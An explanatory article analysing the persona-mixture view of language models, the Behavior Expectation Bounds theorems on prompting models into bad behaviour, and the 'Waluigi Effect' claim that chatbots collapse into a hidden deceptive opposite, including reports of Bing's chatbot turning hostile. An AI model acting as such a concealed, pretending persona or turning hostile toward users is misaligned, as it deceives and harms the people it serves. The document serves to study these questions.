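# Fixed persona mixtures in arguments that language model alignment is fragile

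## Language models as mixtures of personas

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers turn language models into assistants through post-training, a further round of training that makes helpful and harmless replies more likely. They call a model aligned when its behaviour matches what they intended. Many researchers describe the result of post-training in terms of personas, which are characters or patterns of behaviour that a model's text can express, such as a helpful assistant or a sneering conspiracy theorist. In this description, post-training makes the helpful assistant by far the most likely persona but leaves the others in place. Two well-known arguments that alignment is fragile rely on this description. The first is a set of theorems called the Behavior Expectation Bounds, and the second is the claim that chatbots collapse into a "waluigi", the opposite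 of the character their developers wanted. Both assume that the persona is fixed before the conversation starts, so the text can only reveal it.

### Components and weights

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A model that only predicts the next token therefore also defines a probability distribution over complete documents and conversations.

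Such a distribution can take the form of a mixture, a weighted sum of other distributions, which are its components. If the training text came from several kinds of author, there could be one component for each:

P(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + … + wₖPₖ(text)

The weights w add up to 1. The formula describes picking one author at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and having that author write the entire text. The author's identity is a latent variable, which means that it is not observed in the text and a reader has to infer it.

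Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy example in which three types of author contribute equally to an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labelling the articles by author type. Of the articles the network then produced, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent a B-type author, and the other 36 per cent only an O-type author. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, most of the network's articles kept to one of the two sets of beliefs. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with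 98 per cent accuracy. That is about the highest accuracy possible if each token is one proposition, the two sets do not overlap and O-type authors draw on both equally, because one O-type article in sixteen would then be indistinguishable from an A-type or B-type article after five propositions.

Arguments about alignment need only two components. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Behavior Expectation Bounds, start from the sources of the training text, some toxic and some polite. They sort these sources into two groups and add up each group:

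P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ is the well-behaved one. The weight α is the prior probability of the ill-behaved component, meaning its probability before any prompt. In this notation, a well-aligned model is one with a small α.

### How text shifts the weights

Once there is some text to go on, the prior weights are out of date. Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of each component, its probability given the text s:

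posterior weight of i = wᵢPᵢ(s) / [w₁P₁(s) + … + wₖPₖ(s)]

A component gains weight when it gave the text a higher probability than its rivals did. The prediction for the next sentence follows in one step. The probability of a next sentence t after the text s is P(s followed by t) divided by P(s). In the numerator each component contributes wᵢPᵢ(s)Pᵢ(t | s), and the division turns wᵢPᵢ(s) into the posterior weight. So

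P(t | s) = the sum over i of (posterior weight of i) × Pᵢ(t | s)

The model's prediction is the average of the components' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Wolf and colleagues derive the two-component version and stress that their mixture applies to the accumulating text, not to each reply separately. If the ill-behaved component's weight were instead reset to α at every sentence, earlier sentences would provide no evidence about which component produces the next one, and a persona with a weight of 1 per cent would stay at 1 per cent however the conversation went.

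Suppose that the ill-behaved persona starts with a weight of 1 per cent in the mixture. Half of its sentences are rude, compared with one in twenty for the well-behaved persona, so a rude sentence is ten times as likely under the ill-behaved persona. Now suppose the text opens with several rude sentences.

| Rude sentences so far | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Log-odds in nats | Weight of the ill-behaved persona | Chance that the next sentence is rude |
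|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | −4.60 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 10 : 99 | −2.29 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 : 99 | 0.01 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 2.31 | 91% | 46% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 99 | 4.62 | 99% | 50% |

The third column shows why this kind of argument usually works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. On that scale evidence adds up, and each rude sentence contributes the logarithm of 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A small prior weight therefore gives the well-behaved persona only a fixed lead, which steady evidence reduces at a constant rate. Two more rude sentences would offset a cut in the prior from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. A polite sentence is 1.9 times likelier under the well-behaved persona, which adds 0.64 nats in its favour, so it takes between three and four polite sentences to cancel one rude one.

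The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies both change the weights of the personas.

A language model generates text by computing a prediction, sampling a token, appending it and repeating, without ever drawing a persona. As Andreas points out, the model has no commitment to any set of beliefs at the outset, and each sampled token adds information about the speaker. For an exact mixture, however, sampling sentence by sentence under the posterior weights produces every text with the same probability as drawing a persona first and letting it write to the end. To call a model a mixture of fixed personas is therefore to claim that its text has the same statistics as text from a speaker drawn once, before the first word, and never redrawn.

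### Three things that can change

In a hypothetical dialogue, a user asks an assistant to improve a letter of complaint, and the assistant politely offers a revision. The user calls it useless, and the assistant politely offers another. The user then calls the assistant an idiot, and it replies, "Then write it yourself." Something has changed, but it is unclear from the dialogue what that is.

Perhaps the assistant was ill-tempered from the start and its first two replies happened to be civil. In that case, its character has stayed the same and only the reader's belief about it has changed. In the formulas, only the posterior weights change. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), which uses a list of AI-written personas to model human respondents, makes the same distinction in a remark. The prior assigns each respondent wholly to one persona, while the posterior is spread over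 several. That spread represents the reader's uncertainty about which persona the speaker has, not a mixture of personas within the speaker.

The assistant may instead have one stable persona that is patient with civil people and short with those who insult it. Its behavior then changes with what the user says, but the posterior weights can stay the same, because Pᵢ(t | s) depends on the text s as well as on the persona.

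Another possibility is that a rude persona has replaced the courteous one that was speaking at first. In that case, the index i changes between one sentence and the next. The mixture formula has a single i for the whole text, so it does not describe this change unless one redefines the components.

The explanations predict different behaviour if the user apologises. An assistant that was ill-tempered all along is as likely to be rude as ever, and the apology helps only by bringing out whatever civility it has. An assistant that reacts to insults becomes courteous again. If a rude persona has replaced a courteous one, the outcome depends on how often personas change back. The explanations also differ in what they imply about the two civil replies at the beginning. If the persona is fixed, those replies are still evidence about the present speaker, but after a replacement they are mostly evidence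 about the previous one. Repeating the conversation many times would help distinguish the explanations, because hidden ill temper would show in some runs even with a polite user, whereas a reaction to insults would follow the insults. A single transcript can't distinguish them, which is a reason for caution with the screenshots of misbehaving chatbots that people offer as evidence for one account or another.

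Wolf and colleagues' P₋ groups many ill-behaved sources into one sum, and the text also shifts the weights among those sources. From outside, that shift looks like a single ill-behaved persona changing how it behaves.

### Where the picture came from

The Bayesian part grew out of an attempt to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input without further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 predicts "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that every training document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, which the model must infer to continue the document. The examples in a prompt share a concept, so its posterior weight rises with every example.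 But prompts also contain transitions that are rare in training documents. A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation and hardly ever jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the weight still concentrates on the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than these unnatural transitions can obscure.

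In their model, the concept stays the same for the whole document, but it governs a chain of hidden states that can change with each token, for example from the state for names to the state for nationalities. A fixed latent variable can therefore produce different behaviour at different points in the document. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the paper as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Real models may follow Bayesian inference only loosely, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites later work arguing that they violate it.

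Andreas applied the idea to speakers instead of concepts. Human beings with particular beliefs and aims wrote most of the training text, so a good predictor of that text has to infer what sort of person is writing. Andreas reviews an experiment in which Lin and colleagues put different introductions before the same set of questions, which were chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. An introduction that presented a truthful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20 per cent, though neither contained any facts about the questions. The introductions could have shifted the weights the model gives to different authors, or the model could represent a single author who adapts to the introduction, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

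In another study from the same review, Li and colleagues examined language models given stories and laboratory protocols in which things change, such as a beaker that someone empties. The models' internal states encoded the current condition of such objects with up to 97 per cent accuracy, and editing the encoded condition altered the text that followed. So a language model can track a latent variable that changes from sentence to sentence. The study did not examine personas, but it removes one possible reason for assuming that whatever a model infers from a text must hold for all of it.

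Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, introduced the vocabulary for this view. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes that appear in its text, much as one distinguishes the laws of physics from the things that obey them. The essay does not assume fixed characters. A simulacrum can vanish when the scene changes, and another can take over. Janus describes each step of generation as selecting the successor to the current agent.

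The fixed picture is more prominent in Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). Nardo posits a prior over all the processes that could have generated a text and a roughly Bayesian update, in which the weight of each process after a prompt is proportional to its prior weight times the probability that it would have produced the prompt. These processes are whole scenes, possibly with several characters, so a component of the mixture is broader than a persona. Nardo calls the mixture a superposition, a term from quantum physics that can lead readers to see uncertainty about the speaker as a state of the speaker. Wolf and colleagues cite both Andreas and Nardo as inspiration for their decomposition. The persona picture remains in use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) holds that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training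 elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

### What "fixed" rules out

One objection in the comments under Nardo's post applies to the whole approach. The same distribution can be split into components in many different ways. A component can be a character who is polite for four sentences and rude ever after, one who turns rude at the sixth sentence, or one who turns rude and later reforms. With enough such components, any sequence in which one persona replaces another can be described as the behavior of a single fixed persona. At the extreme, every possible text has its own component, weighted by the text's probability, and every distribution is then a mixture of fixed personas.

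The assumption therefore has content only when the components are also limited. The arguments that alignment is fragile use severe limits, allowing only two components or two families of components, one of which behaves badly throughout. Under such limits, it matters that the persona is fixed. In the table above, a rude sentence from the start of a conversation counts as much as a recent one, and once the ill-behaved persona has reached 99 per cent, only contrary evidence can lower that figure. If one persona can give way to another, old evidence may no longer apply, and a speaker who has started behaving badly may stop. The question is which conclusions about a fixed persona also hold for one that changes.

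## The Behavior Expectation Bounds theorems

Wolf and colleagues formalized the idea of fixed personas in a set of theorems, published in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to their abstract, prompts can trigger "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", within the limits of their framework. Those limits matter because the theorems' premises exclude some models. For example, if a model makes one sentence in a hundred rude, whatever text came before, rudeness has a finite probability, but no prompt can raise it above 1 per cent.

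### Scores, distances and misalignment

A behaviour score B gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. Wolf and colleagues assume that a correct score exists for each sentence. The expected behaviour of a model P after a prompt s, written B_P(s), is the average score of the next sentence, weighted by the model's probabilities. Only the next sentence counts, so a model that insults the user and then apologises gets the same score as one that goes on insulting. Covering longer replies would require scoring whole paragraphs, which would change the values of the other quantities in the theorems.

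For a negative number γ, a model is γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every ε > 0, there is a prompt s with B_P(s) < γ + ε. In other words, prompts can bring the average score down to γ or arbitrarily close to it. The definition requires only that such prompts exist, however hard they are to find.

The theorems start from the split P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ and place two conditions on the ill-behaved component P₋. Its expected score must be at most γ after every prompt, and it must be β-distinguishable from the well-behaved component P₊. The second condition means that after any number of sentences sampled from P₋, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence, averaged over the preceding text, must exceed β. This divergence is the average evidence for P₋, in nats, that one more sentence from P₋ provides.

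Some of the results also need a limit on how much the evidence varies between texts, because otherwise an unusual text could provide far more or far less evidence than average. P₋ and P₊ are σ-similar if the total evidence in n sentences has a variance below nσ². This bound grows in proportion to n, as the variance would if the sentences were independent.

### The main theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that a model with such a split, for any α above zero, is γ-prompt-misalignable with a prompt of

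(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

Here log 1/α is the well-behaved component's initial lead, and β is the rate at which ill-behaved text reduces it. Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts the prior weight of the ill-behaved component between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They estimate β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. With ε = 0.1, the most favourable combination for the user gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/20, or about 1.1 sentences, and the least favourable gives (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 6.7. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times less likely would add only 6.9 nats to the initial lead, which would lengthen the prompt by about 0.3 to 1.4 sentences.

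The proof has three steps. First, the evidence in a text is the sum of the evidence in its sentences, so a text of n sentences drawn from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than βn nats on average. At least one text must do as well as the average, so at the length given in the theorem, some text s is at least 4/(αε) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of P₊ after the text s is at most (1 − α)/α times P₊(s)/P₋(s), which is less than ε/4. The model's predictions for the next sentence are then almost entirely those of P₋.

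Finally, the model's expected score is the average of the two components' expected scores, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Two scores between −1 and +1 differ by at most 2, so the model's expected score is within ε/2 of P₋'s. As P₋ scores at most γ after every prompt, the model scores less than γ + ε. (The bound has a little room to spare, and log 2 would do in place of log 4.)

The bound can be loose, as the earlier example of a rude persona with a starting weight of 1 per cent shows. If a rude sentence scores −1 and any other sentence 0, then γ is −0.5 and β is 0.83 nats per sentence. For ε = 0.1, the target score is −0.4, and the theorem guarantees that some ten-sentence prompt will reach it. But three rude sentences are enough, because they raise the persona's weight to 91 per cent and lower the expected score to −0.46. The theorem's figure is higher because it is based on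 the evidence in a typical text by the rude persona, half of which is civil, and three rude sentences in a row are unusually strong evidence.

The lengths in the theorem are therefore upper bounds, and a shorter prompt may work too. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a guardrail, because the theorem needs a longer prompt when α is smaller. Justifying such a guardrail would require a cap on the evidence that the most incriminating sentence can provide, which none of the theorems includes.

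If the components are σ-similar, a random text from P₋ works with probability 1 − δ once its length exceeds both (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ), so the proof does not depend on finding a rare text. With β = 20, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, slightly more than five sentences are enough.

### Prefixes, conversations and selection

Developers often place a text of their own before the user's first message, to encourage good behaviour. Theorem 2 covers a prefix of |s₀| sentences from the well-behaved component. With probability 1 − δ, a misaligning prompt still exists, but the bound on its length grows by

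(β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1 sentences.

Here β′ is an upper limit on the evidence per sentence that well-behaved text gives for P₊. The square root allows for a prefix that happens to be more convincing than average. With β′ = 30 and the other values as before, a ten-sentence prefix adds about 19.5 sentences (15 + 3.5 + 1) to a bound that was between one and two. A prefix therefore protects in proportion to its length, but a determined user can overcome it by writing more.

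The result needs stronger premises than Theorem 1. A single bad sentence must be enough to bring the difference between the components back up to β, however much good text came before it. The extra 1 in the formula counts this sentence. Every bad sentence must also be more likely under P₋ than under P₊ in every context, which is doubtful for a well-behaved persona that quotes an insult to object to it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the prefix is drawn at random from P₊. Developers choose their prefixes, and after one chosen for being especially strong evidence of good behaviour, the user might need more bad sentences than the formula gives.

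In a conversation, the model's replies have the same effect as the prefix. At the start they almost certainly come from the well-behaved component, so each one is evidence for it. If a user asks for something racist and the assistant refuses, the refusal makes later refusals more likely. In Theorem 3, the total length of the user's messages includes β′/β sentences for each of the model's sentences, one bad sentence per turn, and an allowance for chance. For ten replies of five sentences each, with the same values, the user needs about 165 sentences to the model's 50, and roughly half of the 165 come from the allowance for chance. The calculation overestimates how much the user must write, because it counts all of the model's replies as evidence for good behaviour, although some will come from P₋ and help the user once the weights have shifted.

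Theorem 4 concerns best-of-n selection, in which a system samples n replies and returns the one with the highest score. The bound grows by (log n)/β, because the system returns a bad reply only if all n come from P₋. The posterior weight of P₋ must therefore be within about ε/n of 1. Choosing the best of a thousand replies adds 6.9 nats, the same as a thousandfold cut in α.

However, the proof of Theorem 4 has a gap. When all n replies come from P₋, the proof treats the chosen reply as an ordinary reply from P₋, even though it is the best of n. If half of P₋'s replies are harmless, the best of ten is bad less than one time in a thousand, even when P₋ has all the weight. The argument works for a component whose replies are all about equally bad, but if they are bad only on average, selection protects much better than the theorem implies.

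### What the premises require

A model's distribution can always be written as αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, because any sorting of the training sources into two groups gives such a split. The model's average score lies between the two groups' averages, so one group is always at least as bad as the whole, but this by itself has no consequences for safety.

The model that is rude in one sentence out of a hundred has many such splits, but none meets the conditions. Let a rude sentence score −1 and any other +1. A component whose expected score is below zero after every text must make more than half of its sentences rude in the long run. The probability that the model itself produces such mostly rude texts shrinks exponentially with their length. If the component had weight α, the model would have to produce them at least α times as often as the component does, and no α above zero satisfies this for every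 length. The theorems are about personas with nonzero weight, and a model can have a nonzero probability of a behaviour in each sentence without containing such a persona.

The two conditions on P₋ introduce the assumption of a fixed persona. P₋ must score at most γ after every possible prompt, so it must keep behaving badly even after a prompt that contains an apology or a thousand civil sentences.

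The proof of Theorem 1 requires less than this. Its last step requires P₋ to behave badly only after the text actually in the prompt, which can be text that P₋ was likely to produce. P₋ can therefore be a persona that an apology would soften, provided that the prompt contains no apology. But the same text must both supply enough evidence and leave P₋ ill-behaved, and the first step of the proof guarantees only the evidence. The result on random texts can guarantee both. If nine in ten texts from P₋ supply enough evidence, and P₋ still behaves badly after more than one in ten of its own texts, then at least one text does both.

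The condition on β is harder to weaken in this way, because it requires both components to keep their habits for the whole prompt. The sentences of P₋ must remain improbable under P₊ however many of them have already appeared. This excludes a well-behaved persona that adapts to its surroundings. After ten insults in a quarrel, any good predictor gives an eleventh a high probability, so the eleventh provides little evidence about which persona produced it. The condition also excludes an ill-behaved persona whose behavior improves until it is indistinguishable from the well-behaved one.

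Wolf and colleagues support the split with measurements on LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. They trained a simple classifier to tell good statements from bad ones using the models' internal representations, and its accuracy averaged about 95 per cent across 100 kinds of behaviour. From this they derive an approximate split of the probabilities for the next token, but the theorems require a split of the probabilities of whole texts. A model can represent good and bad statements differently without containing a component that stays bad from one sentence to the next.

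### Evidence that fades

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax the condition on β. They let the evidence per sentence decline as a power of the length of the text, from β to β/nᵑ after n sentences, where η is at least 0 and less than 1. By their count, n sentences then provide βn^(1−η) nats. If L stands for log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4, the prompt needs at most about

(L/β)^(1/(1−η)) sentences.

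With η = ½, the length grows with the square of log 1/α instead of in proportion to it.

This count assumes that every sentence contributes as little as the last one. The table instead adds up each sentence's contribution, using the estimates least favourable to the user (log 1/α = 30, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, so that the prompt has to supply 33.7 nats). It also covers values of η that the appendix leaves out.

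| η | Evidence from sentence number k, in nats | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| ½ | 5/√k | 17 |
| 1 | 5/k | 474 |
| 2 | 5/k² | No number is enough |

At η = 1 the evidence still grows without limit, but so slowly that the required prompt length depends on a power of 1/α rather than on log(1/α). At η = 2 the total evidence stays below 8.3 nats, and the proof fails for any model whose ill-behaved component starts more than 8.3 nats behind. The theorem can therefore hold even if the personas grow more alike, as long as the total evidence is unlimited. Its most striking claim, that no positive α is small enough to make a model safe, depends on that condition.

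### The measurements on Llama 2

The estimates of α, β and σ come from experiments on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a mixture from a language model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned copies of the model on statements that express one kind of bad behaviour to serve as P₋, and used the unmodified chat model as P₊. The main behaviour was "agreeableness", for which the bad statements were disagreeable ones. To keep the fine-tuned copy behaving badly over long texts, they joined the training statements into groups of three. This training gave the stand-in the persistence that the theorems require of P₋, so the experiment could not show whether the chat model contains anything equally persistent.

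To estimate the divergence between the two models, they sampled 64 continuations of eight tokens each at every prompt length and averaged over ten texts. The divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 nats, which they took as β and β′, and they estimated σ² at about 50 from the variance. For hostility to immigration, the other behaviour they tested, β was roughly half as large. In a further test, a neutral prefix brought the two models closer together and one bad sentence restored a divergence of about 20 nats, which supported one of the premises of Theorem 2.

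These values fit Theorem 1 better than Theorems 2 and 3, because the β′ in Theorems 2 and 3 measures how strongly well-behaved text favours P₊, and the experiment used only ill-behaved text. KL divergence can differ considerably between the two directions. In the rude persona example, the persona's own sentences provide an average of 0.83 nats of evidence for it, while its rival's sentences provide 0.49 nats for the rival.

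In a second experiment, the chat model represented the whole mixture P. Wolf and colleagues measured the divergence between its predictions and those of an ill-behaved stand-in, and found that it fell towards zero as a prompt written by the stand-in grew longer. Their theory gives an upper bound on this divergence that is close to a straight line, starting at log 1/α and dropping by β with each sentence. A line through the values for the first three sentences gave a ratio of log 1/α to β of 3, so the predicted prompt length was three sentences. They also sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand. The replies turned bad at about the predicted length, and a standard aligning prefix delayed the change by about one sentence.

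The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The ratio of 3 is where the fitted line reaches zero, which means the chat model predicts the same text as a model trained to behave badly. The chat model's replies could hardly have stayed good beyond that point, whether or not it is a mixture.

An exact mixture with a constant β would not follow the line either. As long as P₋ has a small posterior weight, the mixture predicts much the same text as P₊, so its divergence from P₋ stays near β and drops only when the weight shifts to P₋. The mixture also gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the divergences for successive sentences, averaged over texts from P₋, cannot add up to more than log 1/α. A line that falls from log 1/α to zero over three sentences also passes through two thirds and one third of log 1/α, and these values add up to twice the limit. A mixture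 can still produce a gradual decline if the weights shift at different points in different texts, but then the line's height and slope are not log 1/α and β, and log 1/α must be at least twice the height. Wolf and colleagues call the values approximate and note that their bound may not be tight.

Wolf and colleagues also used a different stand-in for P₋ in each experiment, training the two on the same kind of statements in different formats. They chose the format in the first experiment so that the chat model would resist and could serve as P₊. It did not resist the stand-in trained on the other format. By the limit on the total, two sentences at 20 nats each imply a log 1/α of at least 40 for the stand-in that the model resisted, well above the estimated range of 18 to 30. So the chat model contained that stand-in with far less weight than estimated, if any, although the two stand-ins were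 equally disagreeable. Whether an ill-behaved persona counts as a component may depend on details of format that have little to do with its character.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training behind the chat version. Fitted in the same way, β was only 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the chat model's value. They conjecture, but leave open, that RLHF makes bad behaviour less likely but easier to distinguish, which would lower α and raise β. The pretrained model gave bad replies after a single sentence, when the chat model's replies were still all good. The difference in β is hard to interpret because β comes from the slopes of the fitted lines, and a line that starts higher is steeper if it reaches zero after the same number of sentences.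 The stand-ins also differed in format again.

### Later theory

Theorem 1 concerns a model whose behaviour can be changed after training only through its prompt. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control the model while it is running. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) applies expected behaviour to one family of such methods, which add a vector to the model's internal representations. It scores good answers +1 and bad ones −1, and computes how the average score changes when the vector shifts the last hidden layer. The calculation uses the answers' probabilities directly, without assuming an ill-behaved persona.

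Research on simpler predictors shows what a prompt can do to a mixture. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) analyzes an ideal Bayesian predictor of coin tosses that is initially unsure of the coin's bias. A long enough prompt concentrates the posterior on one bias. If the prior has a single smooth peak, however, no prompt can make the predictor expect a mixture of two coins with different biases. Theorem 1 requires only the easier kind of change, since the prompt has to select one component already in the mixture. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) examines a predictor that mixes just two coins. Its predictions depend only on the numbers of heads and tails in the prompt, not on their order. According to the paper, this is unlikely to hold for standard neural networks, which is a reason to doubt that a real model weighs early and late evidence equally.

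Other arguments reach similarly pessimistic conclusions without personas. *Mission Impossible* (2024) divides each prompt into a query and a concept and concludes that jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce what its developers tried to prevent, is inevitable. The paper acknowledges that its framework may not fully cover conversations with several turns. It also assumes that something stays fixed, but this is the relation between prompts and explanations in the world, not a property of the speaker.

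*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which draws on the theory of computation, shows that a system with at least one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, adding harmless text to the longest would produce a longer one that still works. This result assumes that a first adversarial prompt exists, which is what Theorem 1 sets out to prove. The argument also needs a further condition to apply to a mixture, because added text changes the posterior weights unless it is equally likely under both components. Well-behaved text would shift weight toward the well-behaved component and make the adversarial prompt less effective.

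## The claim that chatbots collapse into their opposite

The Behavior Expectation Bounds concern a prompt that someone supplies. In March 2023, Nardo argued for the stronger conclusion that a chatbot will sooner or later turn into the opposite of its intended character, even if nobody is looking for a prompt that would change it. Nardo calls the intended character the luigi and its opposite the waluigi, after two characters in Nintendo's video games. The argument requires the waluigi to behave like the luigi until something exposes the pretense.

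The running example in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt presents him as a man who hates croissants. The luigi really does hate them. The waluigi loves them and hides it. The argument then has five steps:

1. Describing a character to a language model also makes the character's opposite likely, so the model's text comes from a mixture of luigis and waluigis.
2. A waluigi can say anything that a luigi would say, because he is pretending to be one. A luigi would not say everything that a waluigi might, such as that he loves croissants.
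3. One revealing line therefore cuts the luigi's weight to zero for good, while no line does the same to the waluigi.
4. As long as the waluigi has some weight, each new line has some chance of being the revealing one.
5. A long enough conversation therefore ends with the waluigi.

Nardo presents the conclusion as a tentative conjecture and calls waluigis "attractor states" of the model, meaning states it tends to move towards and stay in.

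### Reasons to expect an opposite

Nardo gives three reasons for the first step. One is that texts containing a rule tend to contain violations of it too. If a character in a novel named Bob assures somebody that he hates croissants, a reader may well suspect that the story is about a tyranny that controls what people eat for breakfast, and that Bob secretly opposes it. Outside fiction, an online forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants has probably had trouble with people doing so, and a model trained on such forums can learn the connection.

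Another reason is that a character's opposite takes few extra words to describe. Nardo treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength, so that a chatbot might be polite to degree +0.8 and racist to degree −0.7. Most of the description defines politeness and racism. After that, reversing the signs takes only a few more bits. If each extra bit halves a character's prior weight, a waluigi whose description is five bits longer than the luigi's has a thirty-second of the luigi's weight.

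Quintin Pope objected in the comments that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The natural units for a language model are tokens. Pope gave short descriptions of characters in which the word for "evil" took up a fifth or a third of the tokens, and a longer one in which the moral direction arguably took more tokens than the traits. Nardo had already suggested measuring complexity by the model's own prior instead. But on that measure, calling the waluigi simple given the luigi just means that the model assigns him a high probability given the luigi, which is what his simplicity was meant to explain.

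The remaining reason comes from the study of plots. Most stories have an antagonist, and a reader can often guess the antagonist's character by inverting the protagonist's. *101 Dalmatians* introduces the kind, dog-loving Roger and Anita, then Cruella de Vil, who is cruel and wants the dogs for their fur.

Nardo treats these three explanations as versions of one, but they lead to different kinds of opposite. A character with every trait reversed would be rude from the first line, so a few polite replies would nearly eliminate him from the mixture. An antagonist such as Cruella de Vil is a separate character, and her arrival does not make Roger cruel. The second step of the argument needs a character who speaks the luigi's lines while waiting to contradict them, and only the secret rule-breaker does this. The case for the collapse therefore depends on how often what characters profess in the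 training text turns out to be a lie, which Nardo does not estimate.

### The Bing conversations

The practical evidence came from Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Users published conversations in which it became rude or rebellious, including one that began with a question about when the film *Avatar* was showing. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* points to a list of such conversations and claims that the chatbot switches from friendly to hostile, but that nobody observes it switching back. Nardo explains the asymmetry by saying that polite people are always polite, whereas rude people are sometimes polite too.

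That explanation does not fit the observation. If rude people are sometimes polite, a chatbot that has revealed itself as a waluigi should still give polite replies occasionally. To account for a complete absence of them, we would also have to assume that the waluigi drops all pretence after the first revealing line.

The observation is also doubtful. One commenter found the Bing examples mixed. In some, the chatbot eventually went back to being a fairly normal assistant, and the user had to coax it into hostility again. In the *Avatar* conversation, the user never tried to steer it back. Another commenter had never seen a collapse and suspected that people had picked out the examples in which it came quickly. People publish conversations in which something remarkable happened, and they have little reason to continue them or to post the dull part that follows. These examples can show that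 a chatbot sometimes turns hostile, but not how often it does so or how long the hostility would have lasted.

Pope reported that ChatGPT tended to return to its default manner unless the user kept working to prevent it. In stories ChatGPT wrote from one of Pope's prompts, an artificial intelligence often took over the world by force, and about half the time it later became benevolent. Pope's reports are anecdotes too, but they describe changes in the direction that Nardo had said nobody observes.

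The commenter who had reviewed the Bing examples described a similar return to good behaviour in ChatGPT. Nardo asked why this should count as a luigi and not as a waluigi who had resumed pretending. The commenter thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that it was not a deceptive waluigi, because a plain assistant is the simpler explanation and fits nearly all of ChatGPT's conversations. Nardo's question follows from the third step, since a luigi with no weight cannot come back. But if polite replies can follow a hostile one even after a collapse, then the claim that nobody sees such replies is no longer a test of the theory.

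### An example with two letters

The most important objection in the comments is that the collapse does not follow from the first four steps, even if they are true. An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave. Leo Gao pointed out that a process with some chance of entering such a state at every step may still never enter it, if that chance shrinks fast enough. In Nardo's argument the chance does shrink, because every line that is not waluigi-like makes it a little more probable that there is no waluigi. According to Gao, the collapse is certain only if the luigi is assumed to have a prior probability of zero.

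In an example from Vivek Hebbar, the luigi always writes the letter A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each has a prior weight of one half. An A is twice as likely under the luigi, so after n As the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of the luigi, and the waluigi's weight is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The chance that the next letter is a B is half that weight.

| Letters so far, all A | Weight of the waluigi | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance, at the outset, of a B within this many letters |
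|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The last column approaches 50 per cent and never exceeds it. The model writes n As in a row with probability ½ + ½ × (½)ⁿ, where the first term comes from the luigi and the second from the waluigi. As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving ½. Multiplying the chances of an A at each step, ¾ × ⅚ × 9⁄10 × 17⁄18 and so on, gives the same limit. So the model writes As forever half of the time, even though a B is possible at every step and a single B would eliminate the luigi.

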